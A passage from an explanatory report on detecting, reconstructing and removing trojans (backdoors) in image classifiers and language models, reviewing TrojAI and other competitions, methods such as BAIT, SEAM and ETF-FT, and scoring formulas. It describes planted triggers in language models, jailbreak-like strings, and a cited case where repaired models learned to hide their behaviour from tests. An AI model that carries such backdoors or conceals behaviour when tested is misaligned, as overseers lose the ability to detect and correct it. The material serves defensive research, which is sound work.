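| PurdueRutgers | 96.2 | 28.1 |
| Exness | 95.5 | 11.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7 | 6.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' detector | 28.6 | 5.5 |

The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true triggers divided by the total area they cover. If the true trigger is a 6-by-6 square and the prediction is the same square moved two pixels down and two to the right, they share 16 pixels and cover 56, for a score of 28.6%. An average of 28.4% could therefore come from predictions roughly in the right place, and Mazeika and colleagues report that the winner's predictions usually touched the true trigger.

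PurdueRutgers combined K-Arm with a method from *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that directly minimises the changes to individual pixels, without using a mask. HRI also used trigger inversion in its entries.

A perfect overlap may be unattainable, because planting one trigger can accidentally create others that work just as well. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by training the networks to ignore similar patterns. The low scores therefore probably reflect a real weakness in the methods, especially since the task didn't require entrants to reproduce the trigger's colours.

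### A thousand triggers in one language model

The challenge's 2023 edition used language models. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into each of two Pythia models, which had 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. There were 100 harmful outputs, or payloads, with ten triggers for each. For example, the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" made the model produce a Linux system command.

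Entrants had considerable help, since they received the original models, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of those payloads. They had to find the remaining 800 triggers. The competition measured how often their proposed triggers produced the payload and how closely the wording matched the planted triggers.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar came first on the small model and second on the large one with the entries they describe in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). They used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeatedly replaces one token (a word or word fragment) in a candidate trigger, using gradients to choose promising replacements. With a better objective and careful tuning, they cut the average time to force a payload from 120 seconds to 17. Their official success rates were 97% and 98%.

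Entrants could make the models misbehave at will, but none scored above 17% for matching the planted wording. Random guesses scored nearly as well, at about 14% to 16%, because they shared some words with the triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three standard search methods scored between 10.5% and 13.1%, below the 14% for sentences sampled at random from the same kind of text as the triggers.

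Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the smaller model's planted triggers, and for about two thirds of them the search moved to other wording that made the payload even more likely. A search that rewards only effectiveness will therefore tend to miss the true trigger. A real investigator would have a harder task than the entrants because they wouldn't be given a list of payloads.

### Five poisoned models and their siblings

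The 2024 "Find the Trojan" contest had an easier goal, because each of its five Llama-2 models (7 billion weights each) had only one trigger. Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test prompts and scored how safe the answers were, and the entry with the lowest total won. A month before the deadline, they revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

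Rando and colleagues received 12 valid entries.

| Average safety score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML (first) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (second) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod (third) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
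| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

Mitka found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice" in model 4, and recovered all of another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", except the exclamation mark. TML's string for model 4 shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made the answers even less safe. One other team, A_struggling_day, also beat the planted trigger on model 4, with a score of −6.0. No team beat the planted triggers on the other four models.

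Both leaders began by comparing the models with each other. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The poisoned training data used the trigger's tokens unusually often, so their embeddings should have changed more than most. Comparing models 4 and 5 makes tokens from both triggers stand out, so it can't show which model's trigger contains a token such as "Real". If "Real" also stands out when model 5 is compared with models 1, 2 and 3, it probably comes from model 5's trigger.

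TML took the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison and kept those that appeared in all four of a model's lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for model 1. Narrowing the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to 50 candidates reduces the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to about 300 million. TML then tried random replacements and kept those that lowered the safety score.

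Mitka averaged the differences across the other four models. For model 5, this gave "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. The hint about readable English made that guess much easier.

The sibling models thus supplied most of the information that makes the search manageable, and a real defender would probably not have them. TML did part of its search without siblings. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse harmful requests in the same words, so TML looked for tokens that made this refusal less likely and found its winning string for model 4 that way. Cod also worked without sibling comparisons, generating new strings from its best ones. It did well on four models but failed completely on the fifth.

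### Pictures for people and signals from satellites

The same conference, SaTML 2024, held a contest in which people had to recognise the triggers. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes a benchmark of 12 trojans in an image classifier, with triggers that a person could name. Entrants built tools that generate pictures of what the network responds to, and crowdworkers then tried to identify the trigger from those pictures. This test usefully complements an overlap score, because a blurry picture of a fork in the wrong place could still lead an investigator to look for forks. The organisers later reported that entries had set a new record on the benchmark, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

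The European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt, a 2025 Kaggle contest, applied trigger reconstruction to satellite telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to Earth. Entrants received 45 trojaned forecasting models and a clean reference model. Each trojaned model had its own trigger, a short disturbance across several measurement channels, and entrants had to recover its shape, size and duration. The contest provided Neural Cleanse as a starting point, although that method was designed to find patches in images.

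### Recovering the answer instead of the trigger

An investigator can test each of a sign classifier's few labels as the possible target, but a language model can give any answer, so an investigator who knows neither the trigger nor the target would have to search for both at once. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five search methods to do this and found that they barely worked, with an average AUC of about 0.61.

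BAIT searches for the target answer rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned to produce each word of that sentence after the one before. Given the first word, it often produces the rest without the trigger, much as some TrojAI models completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to about 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them all the same way.

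The most likely next word isn't always the right one, so BAIT can check one word further ahead. In one example, it starts with "We", and the model gives "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. The most likely word after "We are" is "looking", at 0.17, while after "We have" it is "kidnapped", at 0.99. BAIT therefore chooses "have" and continues. It flags a model if the average probability of the words in the best sentence it finds exceeds 0.9.

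Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. Its average AUC was 0.98 on the 122 open models in the main comparison. It also ranked all 20 of their larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion weights. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so they could test it on three OpenAI models that they had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the target answers in full.

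BAIT's perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round is less impressive than it seems, because that round had 12 test models with fixed replies. BAIT depends on the model repeating roughly the same answer, and models with TrojAI's later advertising trojans don't do that.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, also relies on memorisation. Their scanner prompts a model to leak poisoned training examples, then looks for strings that produce unusual patterns in its attention and output. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or target. This approach is promising when the attacker used one fixed phrase many times, but the model has less to memorise if the trigger's wording varies.

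### When ordinary words look like triggers

Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review may well make a language model classify it as positive, even if the model has no trojan. In a search for a planted trigger, natural cues like this can rank above the trigger itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, trained a small model to classify negative reviews as positive when they contained "Tell me seriously". They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

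Their solution is to penalise tokens that work by making a review look positive in the ordinary way. For each candidate *z*, they compute

*J*(*z*) = *M*(*z*) + λ*C*(*z*).

*M* is low when the candidate produces the target answer. *C* is high when the candidate moves the model's internal representation towards the representation of genuine positive reviews. With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or 5.8. A lower score is better, so "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" falls to 2,354th. The program then builds longer phrases from the best tokens.

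On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorts questions into seven topics, the method detected 38 of 40 trojaned versions and raised one false alarm on ten clean ones. It recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the planted phrases, while DBS recovered one. This is much stronger evidence of true reconstruction than most earlier work provides.

The search took about 23 hours per model on a smaller Qwen model with two classes, while TrojAI's limit for language models in April 2024 was 30 minutes. A faster version takes 20 minutes, but it only detects the trojan and does not reconstruct the trigger. An attacker can also choose a trigger that resembles the target class to try to avoid detection. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", although other positive words also set off the trojan in these models, which made it easier to notice.

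Li and colleagues tested only models that choose from a fixed list of answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the method to trojans that make a model write longer responses, in models with up to 12 billion weights. The method recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens in each test of the trigger "Tell me seriously". This extends it beyond classification, but the investigator must still know to measure a single quantity, response length.

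### Recognising a trigger among jailbreaks

A string that makes a language model obey harmful requests may be a planted trigger or a jailbreak, an input that can get past safety training even in a model without a trojan. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a verification stage to the search, which the researchers describe as critical. They rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning and alter the candidate string, then check whether the model responds as it would to a real trigger.

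Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested trigger reconstruction on about 800 trojaned models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that an auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Three gradient-based searches found general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger.

Trying tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger and ranked them by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Because they put the trigger in the pool themselves, this tests only whether an auditor could recognise it among the candidates. For a one-token trigger such as "pls", an auditor could get the same result by trying the whole vocabulary, but this is impractical for a phrase of several tokens.

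Even a first-place ranking can be meaningless. In one Qwen model trained to label prompts safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful prompts safe. In another Qwen model, so many tokens worked as jailbreaks that the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates by measuring how each token changed the link between the model's weights and its refusals, because planted triggers weakened this link more than jailbreaks did.

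Some trojans have no exact trigger to recover. One Llama model was trained to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the trojan, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had learned a broader category of prominent American politicians. In another set of models, the trojan was a negative attitude towards Elon Musk that appeared whenever he was the subject. An auditor who already suspected this could ask about him, but searching for a suspicious string would not reveal it.

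## Can a trojan be removed once a model is suspected?

Several methods can stop a known trigger from working in most image classifiers and small text models, with little loss of accuracy. In TrojAI's one test of repairing large language models, most of the planted behaviour survived. No method can yet prove that a repaired model is clean.

TrojAI held its two mitigation rounds in 2024, its final year. Detection lets a buyer reject a trojaned model, but Reese and colleagues explain that throwing away a complex and expensive model is often impractical. They also credit work by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others with suggesting that repair might avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. For example, a buyer who thinks a model has a 40% chance of containing a trojan can repair it without first determining whether it does.

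The drawback is that repair usually costs some accuracy, and if the model was clean, the buyer loses that accuracy for nothing.

### Fidelity

TrojAI's mitigation score, Fidelity, combines the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that a repair removes with the share of ordinary accuracy that it keeps:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Suppose a repair lowers a sign classifier's ASR from 0.98 to 0.20 and its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.54. The repair removes 0.78/0.98 of the ASR, or about 79.6%, and keeps 0.54/0.60 of the accuracy, or 90%. Fidelity is the product of these two fractions, 0.796 × 0.9, or about 0.72.

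Fidelity multiplies the two parts, so a method can't get a high score by ruining the model's accuracy. If the repaired classifier answered "stop" to everything, a trojan that targets "speed limit" would never work, but accuracy on five equally common signs would be 0.20. Fidelity would then be 1 × 0.20/0.60, or 0.33.

For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A clean model has no ASR to reduce, so TrojAI sets the first part of the formula to 1. An untouched clean model therefore scores 1, and an untouched trojaned model scores 0.

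### Filter the input or change the model

Some defences reject suspicious inputs. Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP alter clean inputs in many ways and record how the model's output changes. They reject a new input if it produces a very different pattern. Boston University's team ran each image several times with random parts of the network switched off, assuming that the model's confidence changes less when a trigger controls the answer. A rejected input gets no answer, so a car that rejects a picture of a stop sign needs another way to decide whether to stop.

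Other defences purify the input, trying to destroy the trigger before it reaches the model. Boston University's team blurred images to remove the high-frequency patterns that form the sharp edges of a typical patch. The final report describes attacks that hide the trigger in an image's low frequencies, which blurring would leave largely intact.

The remaining defences correct the model itself. The simplest is to fine-tune it on clean data. Another is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one. Reese told AFCEA, a US defence and intelligence association, that distilling a large model into a smaller one was a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers. SRI's Tele-LoRA uses a small network to predict a LoRA adapter that will suppress a language model's trojan. This method only requires running the language model on clean sentences, which takes much less memory than fine-tuning,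 but the small network has to be trained on other models with known trojans.

### Forgetting the task and learning it again

Fine-tuning often fails to remove a trojan because a well-trained model already makes few errors on clean data. Training changes weights in response to errors, so it barely changes the weights that support the trojan. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Selective Amnesia* by making the model forget its task before fine-tuning it.

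The SEAM method gives each image in a small clean set a random wrong label and trains the model on these labels. It might label a stop sign "yield" in one pass and "warning" in the next, so the model soon loses its ability to classify signs. This forgetting step ends once accuracy falls below a threshold, which is 20% for a task with ten classes. SEAM then retrains the model on correctly labelled clean images until it can do the task again.

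The trojan mostly doesn't come back, because the clean images contain no triggers. The model relearns its ordinary task quickly, because forgetting mainly changes the layers near the output and leaves the earlier layers largely able to recognise shapes and colours. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues retrained a trojaned photograph classifier on 1,000 clean images, gradually increasing the number with wrong labels. Accuracy and attack success rate both fell almost to zero, with attack success rate falling slightly faster.

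The SEAM paper reports tests on thousands of models from five TrojAI rounds, using clean data equal to about 0.1% of the original training set, or three to five pictures per class for the image models. The scores below use the paper's own version of Fidelity, which subtracts the remaining ASR from the remaining accuracy and divides the result by the original accuracy.

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | SEAM |
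|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Name recognition, May 2021 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, so the method fails if the reconstruction is poor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. Both methods took more than half an hour per model, while SEAM took less than a minute.

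SEAM's lead depended partly on the shortage of clean data. When Zhu and colleagues allowed 10% of the training data for recovery, fine-pruning outperformed SEAM on all four traffic-sign networks with triggers that looked like reflections. On clean photograph classifiers, SEAM lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. SEAM also requires clean data that resembles the model's normal inputs, and an attacker who can tamper with that data could interfere with the repair.

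### Replacing the last layer

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) builds on neural collapse, a pattern that tends to appear when training continues after a classifier has classified every training example correctly. The last layer has one row of weights for each class. Viewed as vectors, these rows tend to become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible. With three classes, they are 120 degrees apart. With *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(*K* − 1). The network's internal representations of each class also cluster along that class's vector.

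A trojan reduces this symmetry because it makes the network handle the target class differently from the rest. In networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, the standard deviation of the arrows' lengths was 0.9% of the average length for a clean model and 5.3% when 5% of the training data was poisoned.

The repair, ETF-FT, replaces the last layer with a randomly oriented set of symmetrically spaced vectors, freezes them, and then fine-tunes all the other layers on clean data. This breaks the old link between the trigger and the target class, and the rest of the network has to learn the new position of each class from images without triggers.

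The table gives results, in percentages, for classifiers of small photographs after repair with 5% of the training data. In the TrojanNN attack, the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons.

| Trigger and network | ASR before | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after ETF-FT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ETF-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet | 95.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
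| Patch, vision transformer | 87.1 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 95.4 | 92.0 |
| TrojanNN, ResNet | 99.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| TrojanNN, vision transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| Gotham colour filter, ResNet | 100.0 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 93.7 | 85.4 |
| Lomo colour filter, ResNet | 100.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 93.2 | 85.3 |

ETF-FT did best against TrojanNN on the ResNet, where accuracy also rose. Its Fidelity there is 1.01 by TrojAI's formula, so the score can exceed 1. The method did worse against filters, where accuracy fell by about eight points. With the Gotham filter, the remaining ASR also had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, so the average of 14.9% is a poor guide to what a single repair would achieve. Each vision transformer result comes from a single run.

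An attacker who knew about ETF-FT could train the trojaned model with a symmetrical last layer from the start. Gu, Javidi and colleagues tried this, and ETF-FT still lowered the attack success rate from 90.7% to 2.6%.

### Good results on images, poor ones on language models

TrojAI's image mitigation round of June 2024 had 24 test models. NIST also released 288 training models for it (287 according to the final report). SRI entered a small network that compares the suspect model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activity so the model can still give an answer.

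| Method | Remaining ASR | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting images | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SRI, correcting activity | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The final report also gives the last score as 0.94. Either figure is excellent, but SRI had trained its network on 288 sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them with patch trojans. A buyer whose model has an unfamiliar kind of trigger might do worse. The trojan also stays in the model's weights, so it would work again if someone copied the model without SRI's software. After pruning, the clean models were right only about half the time.

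The language-model round of October 2024 was much harder. NIST planted trojans in two instruction-following models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, with attack success rates of roughly 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Teams had one clean and one trojaned model to practise on, and the test used 21 others. The leaderboard snapshot in the final report has seven entries.

| Rank | Remaining ASR | MMLU score, all models | Fidelity |
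|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 3 (NIST's example) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The best entry solved much less than half the problem, even though its Fidelity was 0.52. The leaderboard's separate MMLU averages for trojaned, clean and all models imply that 12 of the 21 models were trojaned and nine were clean. Software that returned every model unchanged would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on the rest, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. NIST's example, which mainly shows teams how to package their software, barely beat that score. The best entry's average Fidelity on the trojaned models alone must have been below 0.2, and the triggers in those models still worked about two thirds of the time.

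The sixth entry had the lowest remaining ASR, but the triggers still worked 41% of the time. It also destroyed much of the models' usefulness, leaving them with an MMLU score of 0.25, which is what random guessing would give on four-choice questions.

Language models may be repairable despite these results. The teams had little to practise on, no data during the repair and only an hour per model. A company with thousands of clean prompts and more time might do better, but TrojAI didn't test that.

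### Other contests, other scores

The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2022 drew 1,706 submissions from 44 teams, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *A Competition to Strengthen AI Security* (2023). Six teams beat the baseline, which came from the best published methods. The organisers measured accuracy on clean inputs, attack success rate (ASR) and "poisoned accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model classifies correctly. The winners, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, reached a poisoned accuracy of 98.14% and an ASR of 0.12%.

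Poisoned accuracy reveals a failure that ASR misses. If a repaired network labels a stop sign with a yellow square as "warning" instead of "speed limit", the ASR falls, but the label is still wrong and the car doesn't stop. The organisers found that many classic methods overcorrect in this way, and that many work only on certain datasets or architectures.

In the Anti-BAD Challenge of 2026, entrants repaired language models without training data, clean copies or knowledge of the trigger. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) published these final scores, which are averages over two tasks of each kind:

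| Entry | Text generation | Classification | Multilingual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT (winner) | 91.6 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 90.98 |
| Model trained on clean data | 88.4 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 87.45 |
| Organisers' baseline | 92.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 81.15 |

The baseline averages the weights of several trojaned models supplied for the same task. Because the models have different trojans, averaging can weaken each trojan while preserving performance on the shared task. The baseline did slightly better than the winning entry on text generation, and the winner's advantage came mostly from classification. A buyer with only one suspicious model could not use this method.

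The winner also outscored a model trained on clean data. The score depends partly on how well a model does its ordinary task, so this doesn't mean the winner was freer of trojans than the clean model.

The leaderboard describes each score as the geometric mean of ordinary performance and trojan mitigation, but the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* page describes it as ordinary performance minus ASR. The example from the start of this section shows that the choice of formula matters a great deal. In all four rows, the repair lowers ASR from 0.98 to 0.20 and accuracy from 0.60 to 0.54.

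| Formula | Score for the same repair |
|---|---|
| TrojAI's Fidelity | 0.72 |
| Zhu and colleagues' Fidelity | 0.57 |
| Anti-BAD leaderboard, if mitigation means 1 − ASR | 0.66 |
| Anti-BAD task page | 0.34 |

Only the two versions of Fidelity account for the model's original accuracy, and only TrojAI's version uses the original attack success rate (ASR), so Anti-BAD's 90.98 can't be compared with the 0.52 on TrojAI's language-model leaderboard. TrojAI also included clean models, whereas every model in Anti-BAD had a trojan. The Harbin team's result can't be converted to Fidelity without its models' original ASR and their clean accuracy before and after repair.

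### Why a low ASR doesn't prove that a model is clean

Organisers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the trigger, but a buyer usually can't. The buyer has to judge whether the trojan is gone by how well the removal method worked on other models, whose trojans may have been different.

Testing with a known trigger gives incomplete evidence that a trojan has been removed. Some TrojAI image models have up to four triggers, and a test with one of them could miss the other three. A small number of tests can also miss a trigger that still works. If it works 3% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of failing on all of 100 test prompts. At the Harbin team's ASR of 0.12%, a trigger would still work about once in 830 attempts, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

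Repair can also make a trojan harder to find. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to remove hidden behaviour from language models by training them on inputs that provoked it. In some cases, the models learned to recognise their real triggers more precisely, so the behaviour remained but stopped appearing in tests. The final report also cites findings from BackdoorLLM that even trojans with low success rates can make a language model much easier to jailbreak, so ASR may understate the danger of a weak trojan.

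## Do high scores mean that trojan detection works?

High scores show that a detector can find trojans like the ones its makers developed it on. They are much weaker evidence that it would protect a buyer, because an attacker can choose a different trigger, training method or kind of model.

High scores in one of TrojAI's language-model rounds did not carry over to a later one. In April 2024, two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on 12 test models. In the programme's last language-model detection round, which had 136 test models, Reese and colleagues report AUCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 0.5 probability of being trojaned. By then the test team had moved from trojans that caused fixed replies to trojans that caused open-ended behaviour, and entrants had only 11 models to practise on.

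### Did the teams overfit?

The test team ran the entries from the February 2021 image round on all three partitions to check whether the detectors had overfit the training or test models.

The Purdue team, which entered as Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, began with a poor detector. Its next three entries did very well on the training models but badly on the test and holdout models, a clear sign of memorisation. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it met the round's target. Several entries from other teams also did better on the training models than on the rest. However, the test team found no case in which a detector did much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions don't seem to have inflated the official scores, at least in this round.

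The detectors did less well on rounds other than their own. The test team ran entries from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. All the models classified invented traffic signs, so this was a small change compared with a move from images to text. Even so, UC San Diego's December entries did well on the December models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. Several of the Purdue team's December entries also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February ones.

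By February, the Purdue team had entries that did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But SRI's February entries did not generalise well to either earlier round, so the progress may be limited to one team's method. Huster and colleagues' weight classifier also failed, with an AUC of 0.52, when the training and test models came from different distributions.

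Cross-entropy could also rank the weaker detector higher. In the PDF-malware round, the entry with the best cross-entropy, 0.147, output only 0 or 0.92 and had an AUC of 0.958. Another entry from the same team had the best AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244.

### Trojans that good detectors miss

A detector with a good average score can still fail on a whole category of models. To look for such failures, the test team selected the better detectors in each round, usually those with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85. For each detector, the team then fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model, to predict whether the detector would classify that model correctly. The team used the trees to help estimate which features of a model mattered most.

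Some of the largest differences came from the type of trigger.

| Round | Trigger | Correct on models with this trigger (%) | Correct on all other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name recognition, May 2021 | A trigger type called "word1" | 47 | 90 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | Phrase | 77 | 89 |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | Phrase, in name recognition | 32 | 86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | One that changes an object's label | 67 | 89 |

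Every model with a trigger is trojaned, so the third column gives the share of those trojans that the detectors caught. The detectors chosen from the January 2022 round had an average AUC of 0.88, but they missed about two thirds of the phrase trojans in name-recognition models. A buyer who knew only the AUC would not know about this weakness, which an attacker could look up.

Detection accuracy also depended on ordinary training choices. In the August 2022 round, detectors correctly classified 94% of the object-detection models that had trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and 75% of those that had trained for longer. In the image round of September 2022, they correctly classified 76% of the models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the models with more.

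These patterns don't give a reliable rule. More accurate models were harder to classify in September 2022, but less accurate ones were harder in February 2021. Part of the problem is that the test team had few models for so many variables. It estimated that the settings in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and it had around 300 to analyse. Some of the differences may therefore come from other features that also varied.

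Somewhat reassuringly, the same analysis found that in most rounds the test team's choice of standard architecture or source dataset had little effect on detection. The newer architectures were sometimes an exception, as was TinyRoBERTa, a small language model. In the question-answering round of August 2023, detectors correctly classified about 74% of the TinyRoBERTa models and 88% of the others.

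### The detector's own settings

Detectors have settings as well, and their makers choose values that work on the models they have. The test team examined what happens with other values. It took an ICSI detector with an AUC of 0.987, changed one setting at a time within the range its makers had suggested, and retrained the detector for each of 128 values. It then ran every version on 119 models, which gave 15,232 answers per setting. (The final report describes these as object-detection models, but the names of the attacks and the detectors' scores match the PDF-malware round.)

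| Setting varied | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Minimum examples in a leaf of a decision tree | 1.0 |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 1.4 |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5.4 |
| Number of trees | 6.0 |
| Learning rate | 10.2 |
| Maximum number of features considered | 20.6 |

A bad choice of the last setting can turn an excellent detector into a mediocre one. The teams could avoid bad choices because they had labelled models from the same round. A buyer with one unfamiliar model has nothing to tune the detector on and would have to trust the old settings.

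The Purdue team's detector, which had an AUC of 0.992, was less sensitive to changes in the settings. When the test team repeated the experiment with it, its error rate stayed between 6.7% and 9.1% whichever setting they changed.

### Would several detectors do better than one?

If detectors fail on different models, combining them should help. Reese and colleagues explain why with Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Suppose three detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4%, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

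A group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best entry in the first 11 rounds and trained a set of decision trees to combine the entries' probabilities into one. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry in ten of the 11 rounds, and the average cross-entropy across rounds fell from 0.279 to 0.202. The exception was the August 2020 image round, where cross-entropy rose from 0.324 to 0.334.

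The group used cross-validation, fitting the combination to four fifths of the models and scoring it on the rest. This guards against simple memorisation, but all the models came from the same round. A second study compared combinations on the test and holdout models, with mixed results. It used a linear formula that drops detectors that add little, and a support vector machine, which can learn more complicated combinations.

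| Round and method | Cross-entropy, test | Cross-entropy, holdout |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020: support vector machine, five detectors | 0.189 | 0.258 |
| June 2020: linear formula, five detectors | 0.274 | 0.221 |
| June 2020: Perspecta alone | 0.303 | 0.281 |
| June 2020: IceTorch alone | 0.328 | 0.225 |
| August 2020: support vector machine, 12 detectors | 0.266 | 0.414 |
| August 2020: Purdue team's best test entry alone | 0.324 | 0.389 |

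In June 2020, the support vector machine looked far better than any single detector until the holdout test, where IceTorch beat it. The linear formula still beat IceTorch on that test, but by only 0.004. In August 2020, the support vector machine lost its whole advantage.

A violation of Condorcet's independence assumption may explain the August result. The five best single entries on that round's test models all came from the Purdue team, so they were probably versions of one method that made similar mistakes. Combining detectors still looks worthwhile when they work in different ways, but the combination must be fitted to labelled models and could work poorly on a new attack.

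### Clues that the builders left behind

A detector can also succeed by relying on how the test team made the trojans. Reese and colleagues tested linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity, on TrojAI's language models. The probes had a mean AUC of 0.998 when the target text came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the target text's position was random. The share of pairs they ranked wrongly rose from 0.2% to 13.5%.

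An AUC of 0.865 is still useful, so the probes weren't relying only on the position of the text. But the near-perfect score depended on that position, which a real attacker has no reason to copy. Some results in the 2024 "Find the Trojan" contest relied on sibling models, which few defenders would have.

Mistakes in building a round can also distort its scores. The test team left the March 2021 sentiment round out of its analysis of detectors because teams had solved it immediately and because some of the supposedly clean models contained trojans. Like the wrong labels in the first round, these trojans may have lowered the scores of good detectors. Such mistakes make the scores hard to interpret, but not necessarily too high.

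### Triggers that work only some of the time

TrojAI's official rounds mostly contain triggers that work reliably. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable trigger, and a trojan that works less often might leave fainter traces.

Reese and colleagues tested this on question-answering models with low attack success rates (ASRs). The median AUC fell by less than 0.05, so the detectors didn't depend heavily on strong triggers. The results for large language models were more worrying, because detectors that had scored perfectly fell to near chance in the worst case. The test included only 12 large language models, too few to show whether this was a general weakness or an unlucky sample.

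*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan et al., EMNLP 2025) examines how detection is affected by how intensely the attacker trains a model on poisoned data. Detectors did well on trojans made with the usual settings, but significantly worse when the attacker trained more gently, as one might expect, and also when the attacker trained more aggressively. Standard benchmarks therefore tend to test detectors at the training intensities where they work best.

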